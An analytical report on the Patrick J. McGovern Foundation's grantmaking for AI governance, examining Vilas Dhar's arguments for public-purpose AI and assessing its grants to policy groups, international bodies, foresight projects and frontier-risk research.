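# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's support for AI governance and policy capacity

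## The foundation and its view of who should govern AI

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a private charitable foundation in Boston with about $1.5 billion in assets. It funds organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in health, climate work, education, journalism and other fields. A smaller part of its money goes to AI governance, which consists of the laws, standards, institutions and procedures that determine how people build and use AI, and who answers for harm. Its president, Vilas Dhar, argues in essays and interviews that a few companies and government agencies now make the important decisions about AI, and that public institutions and ordinary people should have a much larger say. The foundation calls its goal "public-purpose AI", meaning AI that is built and governed to serve public needs rather than mainly commercial ones.

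### Where the money came from

As a teenager in Philadelphia, Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) borrowed a library book called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He credited it with starting his fascination with computers and the brain, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Legacy of Patrick J. McGovern*. In 1964 he founded a market research firm that grew into International Data Group (IDG), the publisher of Computerworld, PC World and Macworld. In 2000 he and his wife, Lore Harp McGovern, pledged $350 million for a brain research institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

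The endowment came from the sale of IDG after McGovern's death. AIwire reported in January 2017 that the proceeds would fund the foundation. Akin Gump, the law firm that advised IDG, says the parties announced the closing on 29 March 2017, with China Oceanwide taking 90 percent of the operating businesses. The tax filings in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc* fit this account. The foundation had net assets of $216 in June 2014, received $1.151 billion in contributions in the year to June 2017, and had $1.53 billion in assets at the end of 2024.

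The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation often cites a figure of $500 million in its publicity. *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025), the press release for that year's awards, gives this as the total of its grants over a decade. *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) also gives it as the foundation's total grantmaking. In *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, a February 2026 interview with Dhar for the Indian newspaper Mint, Jeelani wrote that the whole sum had gone to AI. That cannot be right, because in 2020, when the foundation appointed Dhar president and turned to AI and data science, it announced that it had already awarded more than $280 million in neuroscience and information technology since 2015.

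Most of that earlier money went out in the year to June 2017, when the filings show $217 million in charitable disbursements. Impala's *The Patrick J McGovern Foundation Inc*, a data vendor's profile, lists $236 million in grants to MIT, or 45 percent of all the foundation's giving. MIT is therefore the most likely recipient of the big 2017 payment, although ProPublica's summary lists no grantees. Grants from 2021 to 2025 total about $310 million. This combines the foundation's $75.8 million for 2025 with the totals for 2021 to 2024 in OpenGrants' *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grant Funding*, a grant-search company's check of the tax returns.

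### How it picks grantees

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Contact Us* page says that the foundation does not accept unsolicited requests and describes "an invitation-only, hypothesis-driven strategic process". OpenGrants found the rule still in force in October 2026, with rare past exceptions such as open calls for two accelerator cohorts. It also found that the foundation has a public database of grants going back to July 2017, which is unusual for an invitation-only funder.

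In 2024 the board's five trustees were Dhar, Suzanne DiBianca, Steven Verbinski, and the founder's children, Patrick and Elizabeth. Dhar had been a trustee for several years before he became president, and he later sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. He has degrees in computer science, biomedical engineering, law and public administration, according to NCFP's *Vilas Dhar*.

Besides funding grantees, the foundation has in-house technical teams that advise them on data governance, model evaluation, risk assessment and organisational change. It also takes part in policy directly. In a 2023 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, Dhar, the McGovern Foundation's president, wrote that his foundation invests in educating lawmakers and international bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, and works with several companies on principles for responsible AI. His views on governance therefore matter beyond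 the choice of grantees.

### The argument about who decides

Dhar first objects to where decisions about AI are made. His main example is the executive order on advanced AI that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. As Dhar explained in *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (2026), an essay for TIME, federal agencies will test the most capable models in a classified process, in collaboration with the companies that design them. Agencies and companies will together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the government may examine a model up to 30 days before those partners do. The order provides for no comment period or hearing and creates no right that a citizen could enforce. But Trump had talked to Elon Musk, David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg ahead of the postponement of an earlier version, according to an Axios report that Dhar cites.

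Others share this diagnosis. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes the public argument over AI as partly "a contest about control and power". The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns that the industry's current course will disenfranchise large parts of the public.

Dhar then turns to the people affected by automated decisions. Software already ranks pupils, prices loans, sorts patients and screens job applications, and the people it judges often have no way to see how. They may also lack the standing, or recognised right to be heard, that they would have in a courtroom. In an earlier op-ed, *AI’s development still depends on all of us* (2025), Dhar listed harms such as hiring systems that replicate bias, automated denials of insurance claims and flawed assessments in criminal justice, but he gave no numbers for how common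 they are.

He does not expect markets to fix this. He told Jeelani that a firm can use AI to double its output with the same staff or to keep its output level with half the staff, and that markets focused on short-term profit will favour the second. He offers no evidence for this prediction. The op-ed's argument from history is better. Factory workers had 80-hour weeks until labour movements won the weekend and workplace safety laws. The internet created a trade in personal data, and privacy laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation came afterwards. In both cases, much of the gain and loss happened before the rules arrived.

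Dhar concludes that public institutions and communities need their own resources as well as regulation. In *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*, a 2025 interview with Politico, he proposed investing in computing capacity, data and talent so that communities can become "architects and owners" of technology. His examples in Context's *Call for 'moral courage' as AI expert charts road ahead* were an open Spanish-language model from Chile's government and its regional partners, and India's plan for open models that private firms can use to build products.

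Dhar calls this idea "civic infrastructure." In an interview with Imminent, he compared AI to water, electricity and roads. People do not argue about whether water systems should be accountable to the public or whether electrical systems should meet safety standards, he argued, and they expect the communities along a road to have some say in its design. But when AI is treated as a product, responsibility shifts to markets and lawsuits. He acknowledged that treating AI as infrastructure would require governments to have the technical capacity to administer it and companies to accept standards comparable to zoning or environmental rules.

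The comparison to civic infrastructure suits some kinds of AI better than others. A welfare office's scoring tool is a lot like a water system because a public body runs it and residents cannot switch to another provider. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, comes from a private company that sells it worldwide. A town council can refuse to buy it but cannot set its safety standards. Dhar acknowledges that civic infrastructure need not be the only model.

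### What "inclusive" and "rights-based" ask for

Inclusive governance gives the people whom AI affects a part in the decisions about it. Rights-based governance starts from human rights, among them the right to know of an automated decision, to contest it and to get redress. Both terms are easy to endorse and hard to pin down, so it helps that Dhar names particular remedies in the TIME essay:

- a public hearing before a public body buys an AI system, for example before a school district buys a grading algorithm;
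- a right for people to learn that an automated system has made a judgement about them, and to challenge it on appeal;
- public review of decisions about frontier models, outside the classified parts of government;
- procurement rules that make the buyer ask who benefits, who is exposed to harm and who can challenge the outcome.

The 2025 op-ed adds disclosure requirements that would make these usable. Dhar wants the law to require public documentation of high-impact systems, covering the data behind them, how they work and how they are monitored, and a public registry where researchers and journalists can look them up. Without a description of a system, a parent at a hearing can say very little about it. Dhar also wants corporate boards to oversee AI as strictly as they oversee financial audits.

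Inclusion also concerns the concepts on which rules are based. Dhar told Imminent that privacy law in richer countries protects the individual, while many communities in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) regard data as held in common. Under a health AI law based on individual consent, every patient could agree while the community objected and had no one to take its objection to.

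Redress is the thin part. Dhar asks for an appeal, but he does not say what a person should receive after winning one.

### Does the argument hold up?

Critics of public participation have long complained that it tends to stop at consultation. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about US city programmes, ranks forms of public involvement on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism because officials can listen and then do as they like. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which developers draw on a community's time and knowledge and gain legitimacy for a system without sharing control of it.

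Dhar's remedies would give the public different amounts of power. A school board can hold a hearing, listen to every parent object, and still sign the contract. An appeal has more force if the reviewer can overturn the decision, but it helps one applicant at a time and may leave the model unchanged. Procurement rules can be binding because the public body controls the money. For frontier models, Dhar does not say who would do the reviewing or whether the reviewer could stop a release, and without that power the review is also just consultation. His own example of the weekend is a poor fit for consultation, because workers won it by organising and probably would not have got it through an invitation to comment.

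One decent reply is that a hearing before an elected board differs from a company's focus group, since voters can remove the board. The hearing also comes before anyone signs a contract, when changing course is still easy. Dhar warns that contracts and default settings soon become too expensive to undo. Elsewhere in the essay he asks for "a hearing, a vote, or a record that someone could be held to", and a vote is more than advice. But this only works if someone at the hearing can understand the vendor's documentation. That takes policy capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, data and institutions that let a government or civic group write, judge and enforce AI policy. A foundation can pay for some of that capacity, but only a legislature or a court can create a right of appeal.

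Speed is a harder problem, as Dhar partly concedes. He told Imminent that multilateral institutions deliberate slowly and cannot realistically match the pace of private companies, and he told Context that the next five years will set the path for decades. Yet in the op-ed he claims that democratic governance need not slow innovation, citing Wikipedia, which grew faster than traditional encyclopedias once it decentralised its editing. The example is weak because anyone can reverse a bad Wikipedia edit in seconds, but not a district-wide contract or a model that the public has already downloaded.

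Admitting some delay and arguing that it is worthwhile would be more convincing. The delay probably is worthwhile for public purchases, since a school district can already take months over a large contract and appeals come after the decision. Frontier review, unlike purchases and appeals, has to keep up with the AI companies. Trump's order gives the government a head start of at most 30 days on its partners, and an ordinary public comment period could use all of it. Reviewers would need rules settled in advance about which test results block a release.

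The remaining criticism is that Dhar underrates catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from the most capable models through misuse or loss of human control. This criticism has some merit. In the 2023 Rockefeller Foundation essay, he preferred rethinking governance to trying to predict every new existential risk. In 2025, he told Politico he was surprised by how fast the conversation had moved from existential risk, security, governance and regulation to practical uses of today's tools, and he welcomed the change. A year later, in TIME, he wanted public review of frontier-model decisions and wrote that the gravest questions about AI's military, cyber and social power were moving behind closed doors.

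These positions are closer than they look. In the same Politico interview, he said that people do not yet know how to control what agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, will be able to do. His objection in 2026 is mostly to secrecy. He writes at length about who decides on frontier models but, except for autonomous weapons, little about what the models might do. His emphasis did shift, though. In 2025 he was glad to see talk of governance and regulation give way to practical use, but by June 2026 he found governance most lacking for frontier models.

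Hearings, appeals and procurement rules deal with systems that judge identifiable people, and an appeal is no use after a catastrophe. Frontier review is the remedy that addresses catastrophic risk, but the secrecy Dhar dislikes has a purpose there, because publishing how a model helps an attacker may help attackers. An AI reviewer could still publish its thresholds, verdict and reasons without the dangerous details, just as US nuclear regulators hold public hearings on licences but withhold security details. Companies that help design their own tests also have a motive to make them easy, which is a safety argument for outside review that Dhar does not make. The foundation has contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on frontier-model risks, so its funding is less one-sided than his 2025 remark.

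The foundation does not apply these principles to its own grantmaking. Dhar wants a hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, but the foundation gives outsiders none when it decides which groups will have the staff to study such algorithms. Its defenders can fairly answer that a private donor cannot deny anyone a loan or a school place, and that it publishes its grants. But Dhar also described the foundation to Jeelani as one of the primary advisers to governments on AI policy, which is a lot of influence for a body run by five unelected trustees. Some of his audience also depends on the foundation's money. In the op-ed he disclosed that two of the groups he recommends to readers are grantees. In November 2026 he set out his hopes for an inclusive AI future on *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a think tank that had received $350,000 from the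 foundation the year before.

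## The share spent on AI governance and the grants to policy research groups

About an eighth of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grant money goes to AI governance. In 2025 the foundation announced 149 grants worth $75.8 million, of which roughly $9.5 million was for work on AI law, policy, accountability and risk.

The yearly total has risen slowly. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation reported $66.4 million for 148 organisations in 2023 (*Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions*, 2023) and $73.5 million for 144 organisations in 2024 (*Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose*, 2024). The 2025 figure of 149 counts grants rather than organisations, and a few organisations received two. The foundation published the first two lists on 20 December 2023 and 17 December 2024, and Cheney covered the third on 16 December 2025. No 2026 list had appeared by 5 December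 2026, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation has announced a 2026 grant of $250,000 for a project on AI and justice with pilots in three countries (*Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center*).

### The 2025 count

The foundation does not label its governance grants, so finding the total requires reading 149 one-line grant purposes. In the count below, a governance grant is one whose published purpose mentions AI policy, regulation, governance, accountability or risk, or foresight for policymakers. This excludes grants that use AI to study other kinds of policy, such as the $1 million Climate Policy Radar received for AI tools that analyse climate laws.

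| Kind of work | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research, advocacy and foresight (12 grants) | Aspen Institute $1.25m; Council on Foreign Relations $1m; Amnesty International $750,000; ACLU Foundation $500,000; Center for Democracy & Technology $500,000; Institute for Security and Technology $400,000; Brookings Institution $350,000; Center for AI and Digital Policy $300,000; Blue Star Families $250,000; Munich Security Conference $250,000; TechTonic Justice $250,000; The Elders $200,000 | $6.0m |
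| International bodies and forums (3 grants) | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies $1m; HealthAI $500,000; Paris Peace Forum $250,000 | $1.75m |
| Country-level and Global South work (6 grants) | St. Gallen Endowment $425,000; Open Data Charter $320,000; Lawyers Hub $300,000; Derechos Digitales $250,000; LAPIN $250,000; Fundación Karisma $200,000 | $1.75m |

Applying the rule takes judgement in some cases. Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, got $500,000 to assess the risks of AI products for young people, improve their safety and "advance policy protections". AI4All got $300,000 to bring young people's views into AI governance through storytelling. Read literally, both purposes qualify, and including the two grants would raise the total to $10.3 million. The count omits them because most of the work appears to be product safety and storytelling.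 It includes the UN office's $1 million for AI centre blueprints, although that grant's purpose does not mention governance. The share would be 11 percent without the UN grant, and nearly 14 percent with it and both youth grants.

In 2023 the foundation put its own figure for policy and research at "more than $12 million," which would be 18 percent of that year's total. It did not say which grants it included. The closest match is a category called Emergent AI + Society, whose 21 grants come to $13.1 million. Eight of them, including grants for a translation service for refugees and a crisis simulator, are not mainly about AI policy. Without those eight, the total is about $9.6 million, or 14 percent. A rough count of the 2024 list by the same rule gives just under $8 million, or 11 percent.

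Governance spending has therefore been roughly flat while the whole budget grew by 14 percent. The counts are too rough to draw conclusions from the dip in 2024. The foundation described the 2025 grants as support for, among other things, "the institutions that govern AI", but by these counts seven-eighths of the money went to work other than governance.

### What the law lets a foundation pay for

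A US private foundation cannot pay a group to campaign for an AI bill without owing tax. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent tax on any money a foundation spends trying to influence legislation, and a much higher tax if the foundation does not correct the spending.

Despite that ban, a foundation may pay for nonpartisan research, and the researchers may take a side on a bill if they present the facts fully and fairly and do not urge readers to lobby. A foundation may also support a public charity that lobbies with other donors' money, as long as it does not earmark its grant for lobbying. If it funds a particular project, its grant must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget.

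The ban applies to lobbying on legislation, which under the tax rules does not include agency regulations or court cases. The rules also treat school boards as administrative bodies. So the foundation could pay a parents' group to argue against a grading algorithm before a school board, which is the kind of hearing Dhar wants, but not to lobby the state legislature for a law requiring such hearings.

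For a grant to become policy, the money has to pay for staff, the staff have to write a report or bring a complaint, and an official, judge or legislator has to act on it. The foundation controls the funding and can see what the staff produce. Its annual lists give each grant's purpose and amount but not its results, so evidence of the later steps has to come from the grantees' own work.

### Research on automated decisions

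The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, received $300,000 in 2023, $300,000 in 2024 and $500,000 in 2025 for its AI Governance Lab. The lab studies how companies and governments test, document and oversee AI systems. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), its researchers Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 studies of how people used them. They found that the staff who document AI systems often lack the time, incentives and authority to do it well.

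Winecoff and Bogen's findings are useful to Dhar's case for a documentation law but also complicate it somewhat. They suggest that companies could comply with such a law and still produce documents that help nobody, unless legislators also deal with who writes them and what happens when the documents are poor. The paper would be useful to anyone drafting such a law, but it is much harder to establish whether a particular legislator or regulator has read it.

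Amnesty International can change government behaviour more directly because it investigates named systems. The foundation gave it $750,000 in 2024 for its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, and another $750,000 in 2025 for its "Automated State" programme and a new global advocacy strategy on AI. *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined the Danish welfare authority, which used up to 60 models to flag benefit claimants for fraud investigation. One model used data on claimants' ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that the system risked discriminating against migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes.

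A month earlier, Amnesty's French section and 14 other groups had asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family-benefits agency from scoring claimants. A court can order an agency to switch a system off, which no think tank can do. But the foundation may have paid for little of this work. Amnesty was not on the 2023 list, and both the Danish report and the French case came before the end of its first year on the list, so the research probably began with other funding.

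The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington group that also trains people in AI policy, received $250,000, $500,000 and $300,000 over the three years, each time for policies that promote a "just, fair, and accountable society". Its main regular product is the *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index*, which rates countries' AI policies against democratic standards. In March 2023 CAIDP also filed a complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4, and in July newspapers reported that the commission had opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the complaint led to the investigation, because the commission had its own reasons to look at the most prominent AI company in the country and does not usually explain what prompts an inquiry.

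The foundation has supported the Brookings Institution's AI Equity Lab with grants of $500,000, $500,000 and $350,000. Their published purpose was at first research on non-discriminatory AI. By 2025 it was a network of experts in fields such as education and health care, who propose "policy remedies" and contribute to a public repository. Of these four groups, Brookings has the longest path from grant to policy, because the repository helps only if officials consult it.

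The foundation also gives smaller amounts to two groups closer to the people whom automated systems judge. TechTonic Justice, which works with low-income communities, got $100,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025. In *Inescapable AI* (2024), it estimated that AI decides some basic part of life for all 92 million low-income people in the United States. This puts a number on Dhar's argument, though it measures exposure rather than harm. The ACLU Foundation got $400,000 in 2024 for litigation and advocacy that uses AI and data analysis, which is not clearly a governance grant. Its $500,000 grant in 2025 clearly is, since it funds analysis of AI policy and tests for online discrimination.

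The Aspen Institute receives the most, with $1.25 million in each of the three years "to enhance public understanding and policy discourse around AI", plus $200,000 in 2023 for a programme that trains people in technology policy. The stated purpose of the $1.25 million grants is the broadest on the 2025 governance list. It is hard to imagine a result that would show the money had failed, and the largest governance grant should have a clearer test.

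### Foresight for policymakers

In 2025 the foundation increased its funding for foresight, the study of how AI might develop so that governments can prepare. Four foresight grants totaled $1.7 million, more than a quarter of the policy research money. The 2024 list had no foresight grants, and the 2023 list had one, $500,000 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

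The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, got $1 million to give policymakers "foresight tools for AI-era governance". It runs an AI programme that brings together executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups. But the council's *LEAD AI* thanks the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for supporting that programme, and does not mention McGovern. Perhaps the $1 million pays for something separate that has yet to appear.

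The Council on Foreign Relations' *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report* (2026) describes the closest thing to a foresight tool, an exercise in which attendees played through a scenario about the geopolitics of frontier AI. The conference, held in Washington, included 33 people from 19 institutes in 18 countries. A foundation other than McGovern paid for it.

The Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders, got $250,000 to launch a Tech Strategy Group on the security risks of AI. The conference's *Technology* describes its usual meetings, which are roundtables for up to 35 people and summits for up to 100. Many follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and some are entirely off the record.

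Officials do think more freely in private, and these discussions don't themselves decide policy. Still, private discussions are an odd thing for this foundation to fund, given Dhar's objections to secrecy. The privacy also makes any influence on policy nearly impossible to trace. The conference's most visible AI agreement, a 2024 pledge by 25 technology companies to detect and counter harmful AI content about elections, was public and came before the grant.

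Blue Star Families, a charity for US military families, received $250,000 to gather "key thought leaders" to anticipate how AI might affect state power. In the same year, it received $750,000 for AI tools that detect crises in military families. The foundation does not explain why it chose this charity to host a discussion of state power.

Of the four grants, the smallest can be traced most clearly to a published document. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, received $200,000 for "strategic foresight and wisdom" on AI and multilateralism. On 27 March 2026 they issued a call to governments, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Five Elders signed it, including Juan Manuel Santos and Mary Robinson, along with 11 others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Elders thank the McGovern Foundation at the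 end of the release.

The signatories reject the claim that AI moves too fast to regulate, and they ask for urgent action on military AI, human rights and the environmental cost of data centres. They do not name a bill, which keeps the text well clear of the lobbying rule. They also do not name a deadline or a specific measure, so nobody can say that a government has refused. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence* sets out more definite aims, on which progress could be checked. The group plans to press for a global body that sets norms for AI and for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

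### Frontier risk

The foundation has spent much less on the dangers of the most capable models. Its largest grant for this work was $1 million in 2023 for the AI Safety Fund, paid through the Meridian Institute, which administered the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had launched the fund two months earlier with a little over $10 million, so McGovern's contribution was about a tenth of the initial money. The fund has since paid outside researchers to develop tests of frontier models, including tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack.

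This work is useful, and company money alone would be a poor way to fund it because AI companies have an interest in tests that their models pass. Independent donors can counter that interest, but a tenth of the budget gives them little influence. The foundation's 2024 and 2025 grant lists include no further grant to the fund.

The remaining $400,000 a year went to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2023 grant was for reducing the risks of open-source AI, and the next two were for evaluating and reducing the risks of large language models. The institute runs an AI Risk Reduction Initiative on the risks and opportunities of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023), Zoë Brammer of the institute compared levels of access to a model, from fully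 closed to fully open, and concluded that wider access raises the risk of malicious use and several other harms. The paper closely matches the purpose of the 2023 grant. Regulators could also use its levels to write rules for a particular degree of access, which is better than having to choose between "open" and "closed".

Direct grants for frontier risk therefore fell by more than two-thirds, from $1.4 million in 2023 to $400,000 in each of the next two years, while the models became far more capable. Critics who think Dhar underrates catastrophic risk can point to this decline, although some of the 2025 foresight money may touch on the subject, particularly in Munich.

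### Who gets the credit

Most of these groups have several funders. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first grants from Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by ten US foundations, which do not include McGovern. The grants, announced in May 2026, included $500,000 each for CDT, the Council on Foreign Relations' LEAD AI programme and TechEquity. McGovern had given TechEquity $250,000 in both 2023 and 2024 for work on algorithms and housing.

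If CDT's research now persuaded a state to regulate automated hiring, McGovern could truthfully say that it had supported the AI Governance Lab for three years, and Humanity AI could truthfully say that it had paid for CDT's advocacy. Neither could show that the law would have failed without its money. The published grant purposes are too loosely worded to support a claim about credit. According to the Ford Foundation, Humanity AI's grant to CDT covers "advocacy, legislative, and regulatory engagement", while Mellon's version of the same announcement omits "legislative", which may only be an editor's cut.

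McGovern's $1 million grant to the Council on Foreign Relations is even harder to assess. The MacArthur Foundation gives flexible support to the council's whole technology initiative, and the Packard Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* (2026) records $150,000 for LEAD AI. McGovern's grant is larger than the Packard and Humanity AI grants combined, but it is the only one of the three without a visible product.

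A funder has the best claim to credit when the grantee is small, the grant's purpose is narrow and the grantee acknowledges the funding. By that standard, McGovern's claim is good for the Elders' declaration, plausible for the Institute for Security and Technology's early work on open models, and weak for Amnesty's Danish investigation. The foundation could easily strengthen all three claims by asking each grantee to publish a list of what the grant produced and who used it.

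Having several funders makes it harder to credit any one of them for a grantee's work, but it also protects the grantee, because a think tank with six donors can risk displeasing one. McGovern's own grantmaking offers less protection, because the foundation picks grantees by invitation and its grants can change sharply in size from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025 it cut CAIDP's grant by 40 percent and Brookings' by 30 percent without giving a public reason, though there is no sign that either group had displeased it. Still, a researcher waiting for next year's invitation has a reason to criticize the foundation's ideas less, and someone should test those ideas, for example by checking whether public hearings change what school districts buy. The Council on Foreign Relations has one safeguard, which is that it takes no institutional positions, so its authors are free to disagree with one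 another and with their funders. Longer grants with fixed amounts would do more to protect the smaller groups.

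## Support for international bodies

From 2023 to 2025, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $6.85 million for AI governance to five international organisations. UNESCO, the OECD and the UN Secretariat answer to governments, while HealthAI and the Paris Peace Forum are non-profits that work with them. Officials often start from these organisations' principles, assessments and templates when they write laws, although none of the five can pass laws itself.

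| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | $1.5m | $1.5m | none | $3m |
| OECD | $1m | $500,000 | none | $1.5m |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | none | none | $1m | $1m |
| HealthAI | none | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Paris Peace Forum | none | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| All five | $2.5m | $2.6m | $1.75m | $6.85m |

The yearly total fell by a third in 2025 because UNESCO and the OECD dropped off the list. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave no reason in that year's announcement. The two bodies may still have been spending earlier grants, or the foundation may have lost interest.

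### Ethics standards and country assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, received the most support. Its main work on AI governance is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its members adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation asks governments to protect human rights, privacy and human oversight of AI, and it opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is not binding, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

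UNESCO offers countries a readiness assessment to turn the text into national policy. A national team works through a long set of questions about the country's laws, culture, schools and research, economy and technical infrastructure. It consults officials, companies and civic groups, then writes a report that lists the gaps and recommends ways to fill them, such as a data protection law. Laos's technology minister called its assessment a "strategic compass", according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*.

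In the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2024 announcement, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos said the agency was putting the Recommendation into practice in more than 60 countries and called the foundation "essential" to the effort. A grantee would not express doubts in a donor's press release. The figure also counts countries where work is under way, whether or not they have changed a law. Spread over 60 countries, the foundation's $3 million comes to $50,000 each. That might pay for a local expert and some workshops, but not for much of what an assessment recommends.

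The foundation described its 2023 grant only as support for "ethical governance of AI". The 2024 grant added civil society networks, which are probably the more valuable part. A government helps to run its own assessment and has little reason to dwell on issues such as police use of facial recognition. Civic groups can raise these issues if they are involved early enough. Ramos credited the foundation with helping to involve them, but the announcement does not name any group in the networks or any country that changed its plans because of one.

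The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, received its $1.5 million in two grants for the "further development" of an AI Index "to guide and inform policy across member countries". That wording suggests that the index was unfinished at the end of 2024. It is unclear from the grant purposes what the index measures, but the obvious standard is the OECD's own AI Principles of 2019, which call for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable.

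An index can push governments to act because ministers dislike a low rank. But governments can also publish a strategy just to raise their score, so a good index would check whether anybody enforces the rules. The index would help OECD members more than the countries with the least policy capacity, most of which are not members.

### Health regulators and a conference

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, helps countries regulate AI in medicine. The foundation gave it a grant in 2024 for a global repository of validated health AI and a network of regulators, and another in 2025 for regulatory capacity and standards.

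A small country's health regulator cannot test every tool that reads X-rays or flags sepsis. A repository would let it look up which tools other regulators have already examined, and a network would let it hear quickly when one fails. In June 2025 the British government announced that its medicines regulator was the first to join HealthAI's network. Regulators will still need some local checks, since a tool that works in a London hospital may do worse with different patients and older scanners. But a grant to HealthAI can affect policy more directly than grants to the other four bodies, because the regulators in its network can keep a product off the market.

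The Paris Peace Forum is an annual conference on global problems. The foundation supported the 2024 meeting to "advance AI governance" and the 2025 meeting for AI and climate governance. Both grants were for general support, and neither grant's stated purpose includes a specific agreement that the forum was trying to reach.

### The UN grant and where it came from

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) opened on 1 January 2025 under Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. The foundation gave it $1 million that year to design "institutional blueprints for AI centres to bridge the AI divide". The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build and govern AI and those that can only buy it.

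The idea of such centres had come up a year earlier in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose 39 members included Dhar, Gill and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The body looked at seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also proposed a capacity development network, which would link centres that train officials and lend computing power and data to local researchers, and a global fund to help pay for it.

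UN Secretary-General António Guterres discussed the fund in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0, which has almost no AI expertise, data or reliable computing, to tier 4, which trains its own large models. To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs a national AI strategy and a national AI centre. The centre would manage shared computing, work out what hospitals or farms need, run training, and represent the country in talks on international standards. A blueprint for such a centre would presumably cover its legal form, staff and budget.

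No such blueprint appears in UN ODET's *News and Resources*, which runs to July 2026. On 21 September 2026 the office launched a similar one, a Blueprint for National AI Strategies. The programme for UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* describes an interactive platform that guides a government from its first mandate to an adopted and costed strategy. Dhar gave the framing remarks. The programme does not name a funder, so the McGovern grant may have paid for all, part or none of this blueprint. A strategy also differs from a centre, even if a country needs both to reach tier 1.

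Lesotho is the first country to use the blueprint. It had recently adopted an AI policy, and in August its government and the UN held a five-day workshop in Maseru on a national strategy and plans for a data centre, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning*. According to the Government of Lesotho, the acting foreign minister told the workshop that the two plans would help align policy on energy, the environment and education.

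Lesotho is a fair test of the approach because it is starting with its hardest question, how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. The blueprint will have succeeded if the cabinet adopts a strategy with a budget, although a strategy cannot supply the electricity.

### How far $1 million goes

In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* reported in May 2026 that researchers and developers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors on which to train models in local languages. Large technology companies run clusters with millions of them.

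Guterres estimated that a global fund would need $1 billion to $3 billion to start moving a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Much more has already been promised, including a $60 billion fund that an African summit resolved to set up and €200 billion of investment from the European Union. But several of the announcements do not identify the source of the money, and most cover only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

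The McGovern grant is a thousandth of the smallest version of the fund. Split among those 48 states, it would come to about $21,000 each. A grant of that size makes sense only for something many governments can reuse, such as a blueprint, because each additional country that uses it adds little to the cost of designing it.

Inexpensive technical help may achieve a good deal. Guterres cites a course for policymakers run by Germany's development agency, saying that more than 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. This is weaker evidence for the course than it seems, because governments already planning a strategy are the most likely to send someone. Still, it suggests that a lack of know-how sometimes holds ministries back.

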